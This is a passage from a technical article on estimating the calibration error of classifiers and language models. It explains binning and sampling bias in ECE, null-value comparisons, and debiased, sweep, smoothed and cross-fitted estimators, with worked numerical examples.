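Finer bins would reveal this classifier's miscalibration, but the same method can produce another classifier whose miscalibration the finer bins miss. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates how much bins can miss in a milder case, where the gap has a constant size but switches direction regularly. If the gap goes through m cycles over the range of predictions, K bins capture at most a fraction K/m of the average squared gap. With a gap of 0.2, 1,000 cycles and ten bins, the root-mean-square binned error is at most 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

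### Evidence from image networks

Real networks are unlikely to be this erratic. To see whether binning bias matters in practice, Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration error of VGG16, a 16-layer image network with an accuracy of 64.3% on ImageNet. Of the 50,000 validation images, they used 20,000 to recalibrate the network by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters to the classifier's scores. They used another 5,000 to set the edges of equal-mass bins and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error.

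The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose as they added more, so they concluded that the true error was at least twice as high. Their main figure uses squared gaps, but they found the same upward trend on ImageNet with absolute gaps, for both equal-mass and equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, the trend was clear with squared gaps but inconclusive with absolute ones, because the network was 93.1% accurate and the error was small compared with the uncertainty in its estimate.

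The experiment is good evidence that the number of bins matters, but weaker evidence that the true error was double, because more bins also raise the measured error through sampling bias. With 100 bins and 25,000 images, chance alone could typically give a perfectly calibrated classifier a measured error of up to about 0.03 in the squared version. Kumar and colleagues propose a debiased estimator later in the paper but do not say whether the figure uses it.

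Chidambaram and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a wider range on ImageNet, including a vision transformer. ECE stayed nearly the same from 1 to 100 bins and closely matched two measures that replace bins with smoothing. If one bin gives almost the same ECE as 100, the gaps between confidence and accuracy in those 100 bins must nearly all have the same sign, so little cancels when the bins are merged.

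The two results are compatible, because Chidambaram and colleagues did not recalibrate their networks. Platt scaling fitted by log-loss makes mean confidence equal to accuracy on the data used for fitting. A single bin would then show almost no error, and any remaining miscalibration must be a mix of overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others. Temperature scaling doesn't force this equality, but it often brings mean confidence close to accuracy. After temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues' ResNet had an ECE of 1.3%, so its mean confidence was within 1.3 percentage points of its accuracy. Binning bias is therefore probably a bigger concern when comparing recalibrated networks than when checking whether a raw network is overconfident.

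### Why the true error requires an assumption

Adding more bins does not solve this, because a finite sample eventually leaves one prediction in each. Suppose 10,000 test images have slightly different confidences, all close to 0.8, and the classifier is right on 8,000 of them. It may have an 80% chance of being right at each confidence, in which case it is calibrated. Or it may always be right at some exact confidences and always wrong at others, with the two so finely mixed that it is right at 80% of the confidences in any short range. The true error is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. The sample would look the same either way, so any estimate would be wrong by at least 0.16 in one of the two cases.

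Chatterjee and Barber state a general version of this result for the average squared gap. If a classifier's outputs cover an interval around some value c, then for any estimator and any sample size, there is a population on which the estimator's average result is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.08 when c = 0.8. For any one classifier and population, a good estimator approaches the true value as the sample grows, but without further assumptions, nobody can know how large the sample must be.

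The usual assumption is that the calibration curve, which gives accuracy as a function of confidence, does not change too abruptly or too often. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *T-Cal* that continuity is not enough to make miscalibration detectable, because a continuous curve can oscillate arbitrarily fast. They therefore assume a limit on how much accuracy can change over a short range of confidence.

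Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, use a weaker condition called bounded variation, which limits how much the curve rises and falls in total. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, this total is at most 1. They acknowledge that no finite sample can verify the condition, but think it reasonable to expect a rising curve from a classifier trained to tell classes apart.

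A rising calibration curve also limits binning bias. Cancellation within a bin can hide at most half the range over which the signed gap varies. That range is no larger than the bin's width or the rise in accuracy across it, whichever is greater. The bin widths sum to at most 1, and so do the rises in accuracy, so with M equal-mass bins, each with weight 1/M, the total bias is at most 1/M. This bound is 0.01 for 100 bins, but for 15 bins it is 0.067, which is far more than the errors usually reported after recalibration.

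Ciosek and colleagues tested ECE on four invented calibration curves for which they knew the true error. It did very well on three, but on the fourth its estimation error was large and did not shrink with more data. Even after adding a little random noise to a classifier's outputs to ensure a smooth curve, they needed about ten million examples to guarantee a bound on the true error to within 0.01 or 0.02.

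### Is the curve smooth after temperature scaling?

In a two-class problem, temperature scaling doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence. If accuracy rose with confidence before scaling, it still does afterwards, although the curve of accuracy against confidence may be steeper in some places and flatter in others.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order of predictions by confidence, because the new confidence depends on all the logits. For example, predictions with probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 both have a confidence of 0.50, but at T = 2 their confidences become 0.46 and 0.41. A rising curve before scaling therefore doesn't guarantee one afterwards. The new curve may plausibly still be fairly smooth, since each level of confidence combines many different inputs, but this is a judgement about typical networks, and temperature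 scaling doesn't guarantee it.

Errors can also cancel within a bin when accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Suppose accuracy is 0.87 at confidence 0.82 and 0.93 at confidence 0.98, with equal numbers of predictions at each. Accuracy rises with confidence, but in a bin from 0.8 to 1.0 the average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.90, which hides the two gaps of 0.05. Scaling with a single temperature can easily leave errors like these, because lowering the confidences that are too high also lowers those that are too low.

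Lee and colleagues show that the best number of bins for detecting miscalibration is higher when the calibration curve is more irregular, so they question using 15 bins for every model and data set. But *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) calculates that once bins are fine enough to reveal the miscalibration, using four times as many roughly halves the signal-to-noise ratio of a test for it.

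### Classifiers with a fixed set of outputs

Binning bias disappears if a classifier can produce only a few confidences, say 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and each has its own bin. No bin then averages over different confidences, so the binned error equals the true error. Accuracy at 0.85 can be estimated directly from the predictions with exactly that confidence, without assuming that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence. This requires many predictions at each value, so the number of values must be small compared with the sample. Softmax probabilities stored as 32-bit numbers also have a limited number of possible values, but there are more than eight million between 0.5 and 1, which is usually too many for this approach.

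Histogram binning produces such a classifier because it replaces every confidence in a bin with the same number. Kumar and colleagues propose a variant that first fits a smooth function, as in Platt scaling, and then replaces each of the function's outputs with the average output in its bin. These averages vary less from sample to sample than the accuracies that histogram binning uses. When Kumar and colleagues recalibrated each class of CIFAR-10 separately with 1,000 images and 100 bins per class, the variant's calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

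The measurement applies only to the rounded confidences, so people must use those instead of the original ones. Rounding also discards information. If the classifier with confidences of 0.82 and 0.98 gave every input 0.90, users could no longer tell the half with 92% accuracy from the half with 88%. Ciosek and colleagues warn that making bins part of a classifier is likely to hurt its performance, because the classifier is trained without them. Kumar and colleagues prove that rounding increases the Brier score only slightly if there are many bins.

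Language models that state their confidence as a whole number already have a fixed set of outputs. The models Dai and Wang tested used at most 28 different values, so giving each value its own bin would have removed binning bias without rounding. However, the rarest values would have had few answers from which to estimate accuracy.

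## Why small samples inflate ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier almost never gets an ECE of zero. Suppose it makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9. On average 90 are right, but in any one sample the number could easily be 87 or 93, and either result leaves a gap of 0.03. Over many samples the signed gaps average out to zero, but the absolute gaps average about 0.024 because they are never negative and so can't cancel. ECE adds up the absolute gaps of all the bins, so chance gaps raise it just as real ones do, and this upward error is called sampling bias.

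Sampling bias is largest in bins with few predictions. If a bin holds a single prediction with a confidence of 0.9, the gap is 0.1 when the prediction is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. A calibrated classifier is right 90% of the time at this confidence, so its average gap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, even though its true calibration error is zero. Narrower bins reduce binning bias but increase sampling bias, because each bin holds fewer predictions.

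### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (Boelts, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) derives the approximate size of the bias for a perfectly calibrated classifier. The derivation is simplest when B equal-mass bins each hold n/B of the n predictions and all confidences are close to one value p.

1. The number of right predictions in a bin follows a binomial distribution. The bin's accuracy therefore varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)) × √(B/n).
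2. Unless the bin holds very few predictions, this distribution is close to a normal one. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
3. With equal-mass bins, ECE is the plain average of the B gaps, so its expected value is the same as that of a single gap.

The result is:

expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)) × √(B/n)

For confidences near 0.9, it gives these values:

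| Test examples | 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would therefore have an ECE of about 2.9% on 1,000 examples and 0.9% on 10,000. Halving the bias requires four times as many examples or a quarter as many bins. Boelts and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the normal approximation needs at least five expected correct predictions and five expected incorrect ones per bin, which means 50 predictions at a confidence of 0.9. The top right entry doesn't meet this rule, but the exact binomial value is 0.051, so the approximation error is small.

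The bias also depends on the confidences. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, 0.3 at 0.9 and 0.1 at 0.99. A calibrated classifier on a hard problem, where confidences are low, will therefore have a higher ECE than one on an easy problem, even with the same number of examples and bins.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' ResNet from 16.5% to 1.3%, measured on 10,000 images with 15 bins. That fall is far too large to be due to chance, but most of the remaining 1.3%, and possibly all of it, could be sampling bias. With the same number of images and bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.9% if its confidences were near 0.9, and about 1.4% if they were near 0.7.

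More data does not reduce the inflation if all of it is used to make the bins narrower. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) proves that if the bins keep narrowing while the number of predictions in each stays bounded, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model stays above a fixed positive number, however large the sample. This is because the formula depends on the number of bins B and the sample size n only through the ratio B/n. With 50 predictions per bin and confidences near 0.9, the expected ECE is about 0.034 whether the sample has a thousand examples or a million.

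### The bias shrinks as the true error grows

If a classifier is badly overconfident, chance makes the gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin slightly larger or smaller but rarely changes its sign. These sampling errors then cancel on average, and the bias nearly disappears. The following values assume 15 equal-mass bins, confidences near 0.9 and the same overconfidence in every bin, so a true calibration error of 0.05 means an accuracy of about 0.85 in each.

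| True error | Expected ECE, 1,000 examples | Expected ECE, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

So ECE from 1,000 examples is a good guide to whether a raw network is overconfident by ten points, but a poor guide to which of two recalibration methods works better. This is because recalibration moves the network towards the top row, where a true difference of 0.02 shrinks to an expected difference of 0.007. Subtracting the 0.029 from every result would not fix this, because it would turn a true error of 0.05 into 0.027.

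### Simulations based on real networks

Real networks have a range of confidences, and their true calibration errors are unknown. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) therefore simulated networks whose true errors they could calculate. They started from ten published sets of outputs, produced by four types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They fitted a smooth distribution of confidences to each set, along with a rising curve relating accuracy to confidence. Together, these determine the true error. They then drew 1,000 artificial samples of each size, computed ECE on every sample and subtracted the true error from the average ECE.

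The fits are only roughly right. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average ECE was 8.4% on the artificial data and 6.7% on the real outputs. Roelofs and colleagues also use squared gaps, so their percentages are not comparable with ordinary ECE. Squared gaps make the sampling bias about 25% larger for a perfectly calibrated classifier with equal-mass bins and confidences near one value.

They varied the true error by replacing the fitted accuracy curves with a family of curves ranging from perfect to very poor calibration. The bias was largest at perfect calibration and generally fell as the true error rose. With 5,000 examples, standard ECE could still be off by two percentage points for a perfectly calibrated classifier. With 200 examples, an ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

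The number of bins that minimized bias grew with the sample size, since larger samples can fill more bins. It also depended on the classifier, and was four or fewer for a perfectly calibrated one, which has no binning bias to reduce. Using this to choose the number of bins for a real network therefore requires already knowing roughly how well calibrated the network is.

Roelofs and colleagues also checked whether the bias affects the choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten sets of outputs, they chose among histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling, once by standard ECE and once by their estimate of the true error. The two choices agreed in only three cases. Their estimate comes from fitted curves, and some of the methods may have been nearly tied, so the result suggests that the bias can change the choice but doesn't reliably measure how often.

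They recommend equal-mass bins, which had a smaller bias than equal-width bins in their simulations. Boelts and colleagues, however, found that equal-mass bins systematically raised the ECE to expect from a perfectly calibrated classifier. The choice of norm can explain the disagreement. Suppose 920 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.98, and the other 80 are split evenly among 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the approximate sampling bias is:

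| Ten bins | Absolute gaps | Squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-width | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Equal-mass | 0.013 | 0.018 |

With absolute gaps, equal-mass bins inflate ECE more than equal-width bins because all ten contain predictions, while five of the equal-width bins are empty. Squaring the gaps gives the four sparse equal-width bins much more influence, because a bin with 20 predictions often has a large gap by chance. For a well-calibrated network, the advice to use equal-mass bins may therefore not hold for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps.

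### How much miscalibration a sample can reveal

Sampling bias makes an ECE hard to interpret on its own, but a sample may still show that a classifier is miscalibrated if a perfectly calibrated one would rarely get an ECE that high. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test of this kind with a 5% false-alarm rate. They found that detecting a true calibration error of 2% takes more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%.

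These limits come from confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a hard case because outcomes at a confidence of 0.5 vary more than outcomes at 0.95. Most image networks give mainly high confidences, so they should need fewer examples. The limits also apply to squared gaps and to the estimators that Roelofs and colleagues tested.

Comparing overall accuracy with mean confidence is simpler and does much better when the miscalibration has the same direction everywhere. If a classifier's confidences are near 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.88, this test would detect the difference about 80% of the time with roughly 1,800 examples. It misses a classifier that is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, which is the more likely case after recalibration.

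The number of bins affects the smallest detectable calibration error less than it affects the bias. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, the signal-to-noise ratio of a calibration test is proportional to nε²/√B for small errors, where n is the number of examples, B is the number of bins, and ε is the binned error. Quadrupling the number of bins doubles the sampling bias but raises the smallest detectable error by only about 40%. The number of examples matters more, because quadrupling it halves the smallest detectable error.

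### Balancing the two biases

Futami and Fujisawa (2024) analyse both biases together in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. They prove that ECE, averaged over repeated samples, is never below the binned error. The binned error is never above the true error, so the average ECE can be above or below the true error. It tends to be too low with few bins and a large sample, and too high with many bins and a small sample.

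For equal-width bins, they show that the average distance between ECE and the true error is at most:

(1 + L)/B + √(2 ln 2 × B/n)

The left-hand term bounds the binning bias and falls as the number of bins B rises, while the right-hand term bounds the sampling error and grows with B. L is the steepest slope the calibration curve may have, so if L is 1, a change of 0.1 in confidence changes accuracy by at most 0.1.

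The bound is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n, and it then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). With eight times as many examples, the best number of bins doubles and the bound halves. The error of an ordinary average halves with only four times as many examples. Futami and Fujisawa argue that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. They also show that binning cannot achieve a faster rate when the calibration curve is smoother.

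Two of the theorem's assumptions matter in practice. Confidence must vary continuously, which rules out language models that state their confidence in round numbers. The calibration curve must also have a limited slope, which nobody can verify from a finite sample. The theorem covers two-class problems, but it can also apply to the confidence of a classifier with many classes if "right" and "wrong" are treated as the two classes.

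The cube-root rule describes how the number of bins should grow, but not what number to start from. For L = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is smallest at about 49 bins, where it equals 0.12. That is ten times the ECE of many recalibrated networks, so the bound is almost useless for estimating the actual error in such a case. It is this loose because it has to hold for every curve with a slope of at most 1, including curves much harder to measure than those of real networks. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, 49 bins would be far too many.

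### When errors are rare

A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes on a test set, so its overconfidence is harder to detect. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99. If it is calibrated, it makes about 10 mistakes on 1,000 examples, give or take 3. If it is wrong 1.5% of the time, it makes about 15, give or take 4. That is 50% more mistakes than its confidence implies, but 1,000 examples are often too few to distinguish the two cases.

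*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) extends the cube-root analysis to this situation and concludes that the smallest achievable estimation error is proportional to (Lε/n)^(1/3), where ε is now the classifier's error rate. As mistakes become rarer, outcomes vary less, so calibration becomes easier to measure in absolute terms, but the calibration errors that matter also become smaller. By this formula, measuring the calibration error to within half the error rate requires 8L/ε² examples. With L = 1, that is 3,200 examples for a classifier with a 5% error rate and 80,000 for one with a 1% error rate.

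Wang's claim that no estimator can beat this law is stronger than the proof allows. The proof assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes at a limited rate and that many confidences lie close to 1 − ε. A classifier with very high confidence in most answers and low confidence in the rest may not meet these assumptions. Wang acknowledges that the upper and lower limits differ by a logarithmic factor. The result concerns the hardest calibration curve the assumptions allow, and a curve with a simple known shape can be much easier to measure.

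The "verification floors" that Wang calculates for well-known benchmarks are less reliable than the general formula because they set an unknown constant to 1 and depend on L, which is hard to estimate. For one language model on MMLU, Wang's tables give L as 2.45 in one place and 5.00 in another, with floors of 0.031 and 0.039. Wang also reports that 77% of comparisons between three models on individual MMLU subjects are noise, but that figure is based on comparing differences in accuracy with floors for calibration error, and Wang notes that accuracy is easier to measure.

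The floors still give a rough idea of scale. On the full MMLU test of 14,042 questions, they are about 0.03, while the three models had ECEs of 0.118, 0.143 and 0.262. The test is therefore large enough to show that all three are badly calibrated, but perhaps not to confirm an improvement of 0.01.

Wang's remedy is to choose which examples to label. Someone with a large pool of unlabelled inputs can see the model's confidences before labelling any of them, then label inputs at the confidence levels where labels are most informative. In theory, the estimation error then shrinks in proportion to √(ε/n), without the cube root. In experiments on MMLU with 2,000 labels, the average error was below 0.01 for all three models. Most benchmarks have a fixed set of labelled questions, so this approach is mainly useful to a company or hospital that tests a model on its own data.

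### Comparing ECE with a null value

The formula for a perfectly calibrated classifier assumes that all confidences are close to one value. Simulation removes this restriction. The null ECE is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences, sample size and bins. To calculate it:

1. Keep the model's confidences and discard the real outcomes.
2. Mark each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, so that a prediction with confidence 0.8 is right in 80% of the simulations.
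3. Compute ECE from these invented outcomes.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and take the average.

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan et al., 2026) uses 200 repetitions to evaluate models that choose from a list of options. With 500 examples per question and 15 equal-width bins, the null ECE ranged from 0.002 for questions that a model answered with near certainty to 0.049 for questions it was unsure about. An ECE of 0.04 would be strong evidence of miscalibration on the first kind of question but unremarkable on the second. *Typedbench* therefore reports the ratio of ECE to null ECE and never compares raw ECE between questions. The ratio averages 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by chance.

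One of their tasks was to assign customer complaints a priority from 0 to 4. One version of Laya, the model that Khan and Misri recalibrated, had a ratio of 1.3, so its ECE was no higher than chance could explain, while another version had a ratio of 3.3. The better-calibrated version was still not useful, because it was right only 38% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Google's Gemma 4 31B was right 67% of the time but had a ratio of 25.

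The null value can also explain why ECE changes with the number of bins. Boelts and colleagues trained a network to infer the settings of a simulated queue, two of which had five possible values each. On 1,000 test cases, the network's ECE rose from 0.025 with 5 bins to 0.059 with 50. Their estimate of the null ECE, which they calculated from a formula instead of by simulation, rose from 0.019 to 0.056, so almost all of the increase was sampling bias. At every number of bins they tried, the observed ECE was within the range that contains 95% of results for a perfectly calibrated model.

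An ECE within this range does not prove that a model is calibrated. In the earlier case of 15 bins, 1,000 examples and confidences near 0.9, a model with a true calibration error of 0.02 would have an ECE above the 95% limit only about a third of the time.

The ratio also measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, not its size. With a null ECE of 0.002, a ratio of 4 means an ECE of only 0.008, which few users would care about. For a fixed true error, the ratio grows with the sample size. In the same example, a true error of 0.05 gives a ratio of about 1.9 with 1,000 examples and 5.4 with 10,000. It is best to report the ECE, the null ECE and the number of examples together.

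### Comparing models tested on different samples

Sampling bias can give the worse-calibrated of two models the lower ECE. Suppose one company tests model A, which has a true calibration error of 0.02, on 10,000 examples, and another tests model B, which is perfectly calibrated, on 1,000. With 15 bins and confidences near 0.9, the expected ECE is 0.021 for A and 0.029 for B, so anyone who compared these values would choose A.

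A confidence interval does not solve the problem, because it describes how much ECE varies from sample to sample, not how far its average is from the truth. Testing both models on the same number of examples is better. If A's results are available for each example, one can compute ECE on many random subsets of 1,000 and average the values. This raises A's expected ECE to 0.036, which puts the models in the right order. But the difference between them is small compared with the variation in B's single test, so the order could still be wrong by chance.

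Two models evaluated on the same test set can have different sampling biases in ECE if their confidences differ. An accurate model with confidences near 0.99 has a smaller bias than a less accurate one with confidences near 0.7. Calculating a separate null ECE for each model shows how much of the gap between their ECEs sampling bias could explain.

The same problem arises when comparing groups within a single test set. If a hospital has 10,000 test scans, 500 of them from children, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.9 would have an expected ECE of 0.009 overall and 0.041 for the children. The hospital could wrongly conclude that the classifier's confidence is less trustworthy for children. Sampling bias may also explain part of the rise in Laya's ECE when Khan and Misri computed it separately for each question type, since each type had only a fraction of the test items.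 But they also found overconfidence on questions with many options. Overconfidence is a signed gap, which chance does not systematically inflate, so at least that difference is probably real.

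## Estimators that correct the bias or avoid bins

Comparing ECE with its null value shows whether chance could explain a result, but it does not improve the estimate of the true calibration error. Several other estimators aim to give a better estimate, either by keeping the bins and removing or limiting the sampling bias, or by avoiding bins.

### Subtracting chance from squared gaps

Sampling bias is easy to remove when the gaps are squared. Suppose a bin holds n_b predictions and the classifier's long-run accuracy in that bin is p. The observed accuracy ȳ_b varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n_b, and chance raises the average squared gap by exactly this amount. Nobody knows p, but ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1) has the same average value, so the debiased estimator subtracts it in every bin:

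debiased squared error = Σ (n_b / n) × [(conf_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)]

Kumar and colleagues took the formula from two meteorological papers of 2012, one by Bröcker and one by Ferro and Fricker.

Suppose a bin holds 50 predictions with a confidence of 0.90, and 42 of them are right. The accuracy is 0.84 and the squared gap is 0.0036. Subtracting the correction of 0.84 × 0.16 / 49, or 0.0027, leaves 0.0009, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.03 instead of 0.06. If 44 predictions had been right, the squared gap of 0.0004 would have been smaller than the correction of 0.0022, and the bin would have contributed −0.0018. Negative contributions have to stay in the sum because they offset the bins in which chance made the gap too large. If the total is negative, it is sensible to report zero.

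Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction also reduces the amount of data needed. To estimate the squared error to within half its value, the plain version needs a number of examples proportional to the number of bins B, while the debiased version needs a number proportional to √B, ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore quadruples the data needed for the plain version but only doubles it for the debiased version. In the plain version, each bin adds an upward bias of about 1/n, for a total of about B/n. After the correction, the remaining errors are positive in some bins and negative in others, so they largely cancel. The proof requires every bin to hold at least 1/(2B) of the predictions, which is a reason to use equal-mass bins.

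They checked this on CIFAR-10 by recalibrating a network with 3,000 images and treating the other 7,000 as the whole population. They then drew small samples from the 7,000 a thousand times. The debiased estimates were much closer to the calibration error on all 7,000 images, especially with small samples or 100 bins per class.

The correction does not directly reduce binning bias, because opposite gaps within a bin still cancel before anything is subtracted. It helps indirectly by making narrower bins practical.

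### Why ordinary ECE has no exact correction

The same subtraction does not work for absolute gaps. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no estimator of the absolute error can be unbiased, even for a two-class model that always gives the positive class a probability of 0.5. If that class's actual frequency is θ, the true calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The probability of any particular sample of n outcomes is a product of θs and (1 − θ)s, so the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in θ. No polynomial can equal |θ − 0.5| for every θ, because |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5 and polynomials are smooth. The squared error, (θ − 0.5)², avoids this problem because it is a polynomial.

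The corner lies exactly where the model is calibrated. Since sampling bias shrinks as the true gap grows, the right correction depends on the gap being estimated. Kumar and colleagues propose a correction for ordinary ECE that gave more accurate estimates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they call it heuristic and leave open whether it has provable guarantees. For anyone who needs a corrected figure, the squared version is better justified.

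### Letting accuracy set the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues propose a method that works with either kind of gap. Their monotonic sweep assumes that accuracy truly rises with confidence, so that any fall from one bin to the next must be due to chance. It uses as many bins as it can before such a fall appears:

1. Sort the predictions by confidence and cut them into two equal-mass bins.
2. Compute the accuracy in each bin.
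3. If accuracy never falls from one bin to the next, add a bin and repeat.
4. At the first fall, go back to the previous number of bins and compute ECE with it.

The ten predictions used earlier to illustrate ECE have accuracies of 0.60 and 0.80 when split into two bins, and 0.67, 0.67 and 0.75 when split into three bins of three, three and four predictions. With four bins, the last accuracy is lower than the one before it, so the sweep uses three bins and gives an ECE of 0.138. A program that puts the extra prediction in the first bin instead would find accuracies of 0.50, 1.00 and 0.67 with three bins, so it would stop at two and report 0.094. Such details should matter less with thousands of predictions, but the sweep does not remove every arbitrary choice.

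In simulations based on real networks, the sweep had an average absolute bias of 0.347 percentage points, against 0.504 for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins. The debiased estimator had the smaller bias when Roelofs and colleagues made the simulated networks perfectly calibrated. This makes sense because the sweep limits the number of bins but subtracts nothing, so chance gaps in the remaining bins still count as miscalibration. They concede that choosing between the two is to some degree "splitting hairs", since both did better than standard ECE. For comparing recalibrated networks, which are close to calibrated, their results favour the debiased estimator. In their test of choosing a recalibration method, using the sweep led to the same choice as using their estimate of the true error in seven of the ten cases, against three for standard ECE.

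The simulations don't test the assumption behind the sweep, because every accuracy curve in them rises by construction. Roelofs and colleagues argue from theory that a classifier trained by log-loss on unlimited data should have a rising curve. This argument is reasonable for a well-trained model on a two-class problem, but weaker for the top confidence of a network with many classes, where even temperature scaling can change how the predictions rank by confidence.

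If accuracy does fall somewhere as confidence rises, the sweep can miss the miscalibration entirely. The earlier classifier has 92% accuracy at confidence 0.82 and 88% at confidence 0.98. Two bins show this drop, so the sweep goes back to a single bin and reports an error of about zero instead of 0.10. More data makes this failure more likely, because the drop is then more likely to appear in the sample.

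If the sweep stops at one or two bins on several thousand examples, accuracy probably falls somewhere as confidence rises, or confidence has little to do with accuracy. Anyone who uses the sweep should therefore report the number of bins it chose. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses it for all its ECE figures on 30 open-weight language models, with data sets ranging from 421 questions to more than 14,000. On 421 questions, a chance dip in accuracy can stop the sweep very early, so a low ECE there may partly reflect wide bins.

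### Replacing bins with smoothing

Kernel methods estimate accuracy at each confidence level from nearby predictions, giving less weight to those further away. This removes the bin edges, but someone still has to choose the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall. A wide bandwidth lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, as wide bins do, and a narrow one picks up chance variation.

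Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, obtained good results with a standard rule for choosing the kernel estimator's bandwidth. They trained four types of classifier on artificial data, computed near-exact calibration errors from two million further examples, and tried several estimators on samples of 30 to 500. For the top confidence, the kernel estimator was the most accurate at almost every sample size, although many others did about as well above 300 examples. For errors measured class by class, no estimator was clearly best. Posocco and Bonnefoy suspect the bandwidth rule fails there because most of the probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.

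Good results with one kernel and bandwidth rule seem to be little evidence that another will work well. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, a different kernel estimator had by far the largest bias of the methods they compared on realistic networks, yet the smallest on perfectly calibrated ones. Its poor result may be because real networks often produce confidences close to 1. Roelofs and colleagues attribute it to the bandwidth rule and the shape of the kernel, which the estimator's inventors had tested on a smoother distribution of confidences. A third kernel estimator, for whole lists of class probabilities, overestimated the error in 99% of the cases that Berta and colleagues tested.

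Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, sets its bandwidth automatically. It takes the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence for each prediction and blurs these differences along the confidence scale from 0 to 1 with a bell-shaped curve of width σ, so that nearby positive and negative differences cancel. It then averages the absolute value of the result over that scale. Smooth ECE is the value of σ that equals this average. For example, if σ = 0.05 gives an average of 0.05, smooth ECE is 0.05.

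Smooth ECE measures something other than the true calibration error. For the classifier with opposite gaps of 0.10 at confidences 0.82 and 0.98, it would settle at about 0.07 even with unlimited data, because the two blurred curves overlap. The difference is much larger in the earlier two-class example, with probabilities just below and just above 0.5, where the true calibration error is almost 0.5 but smooth ECE is close to zero.

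Both figures are defensible. Smooth ECE tracks the "distance from calibration", which is roughly how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. In that example, they need to move only slightly, to exactly 0.5. Small changes in the predictions have little effect on a measure of this kind, and it requires no assumption about how smoothly accuracy varies. But someone who acts on the exact probabilities, treating 0.501 differently from 0.499, needs the true calibration error. Smoothed measures and ECE nearly agreed for the raw image networks that Chidambaram and colleagues tested, so the distinction matters mainly when gaps change sign over a short range.

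### Fitting on one part of the data and measuring on another

ECE uses the same outcomes twice, first to decide whether a bin is overconfident or underconfident and then to measure by how much. As a result, gaps due to chance always count as positive. V-ECE, an estimator by Berta and colleagues, separates the two steps. It divides the test set into five parts and fits a recalibration function on four of them. On the fifth, it uses the function only to decide the direction of the error at each confidence. If the function puts the accuracy below the stated confidence, V-ECE counts confidence minus outcome. Otherwise, it counts outcome minus confidence. It repeats this for each part and averages the results.

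Suppose the fifth part contains 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 85 are right. If the function estimates their accuracy at 0.87, they contribute 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. An estimate of 0.60 would give the same contribution, because only whether the estimate is below or above the confidence matters. An estimate of 0.93 would give −0.05. Getting this direction wrong can only lower the average result, so V-ECE is never above the true error on average, whatever function one fits. Setting negative totals to zero weakens this guarantee slightly.

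By default, the recalibration function combines temperature scaling with a small set of decision trees. To test it, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers on test sets of about 950 to 9,600 examples. They used another model to learn a plausible accuracy curve for each classifier and drew new outcomes from that curve, so they knew the true calibration error, which had a median of 0.012.

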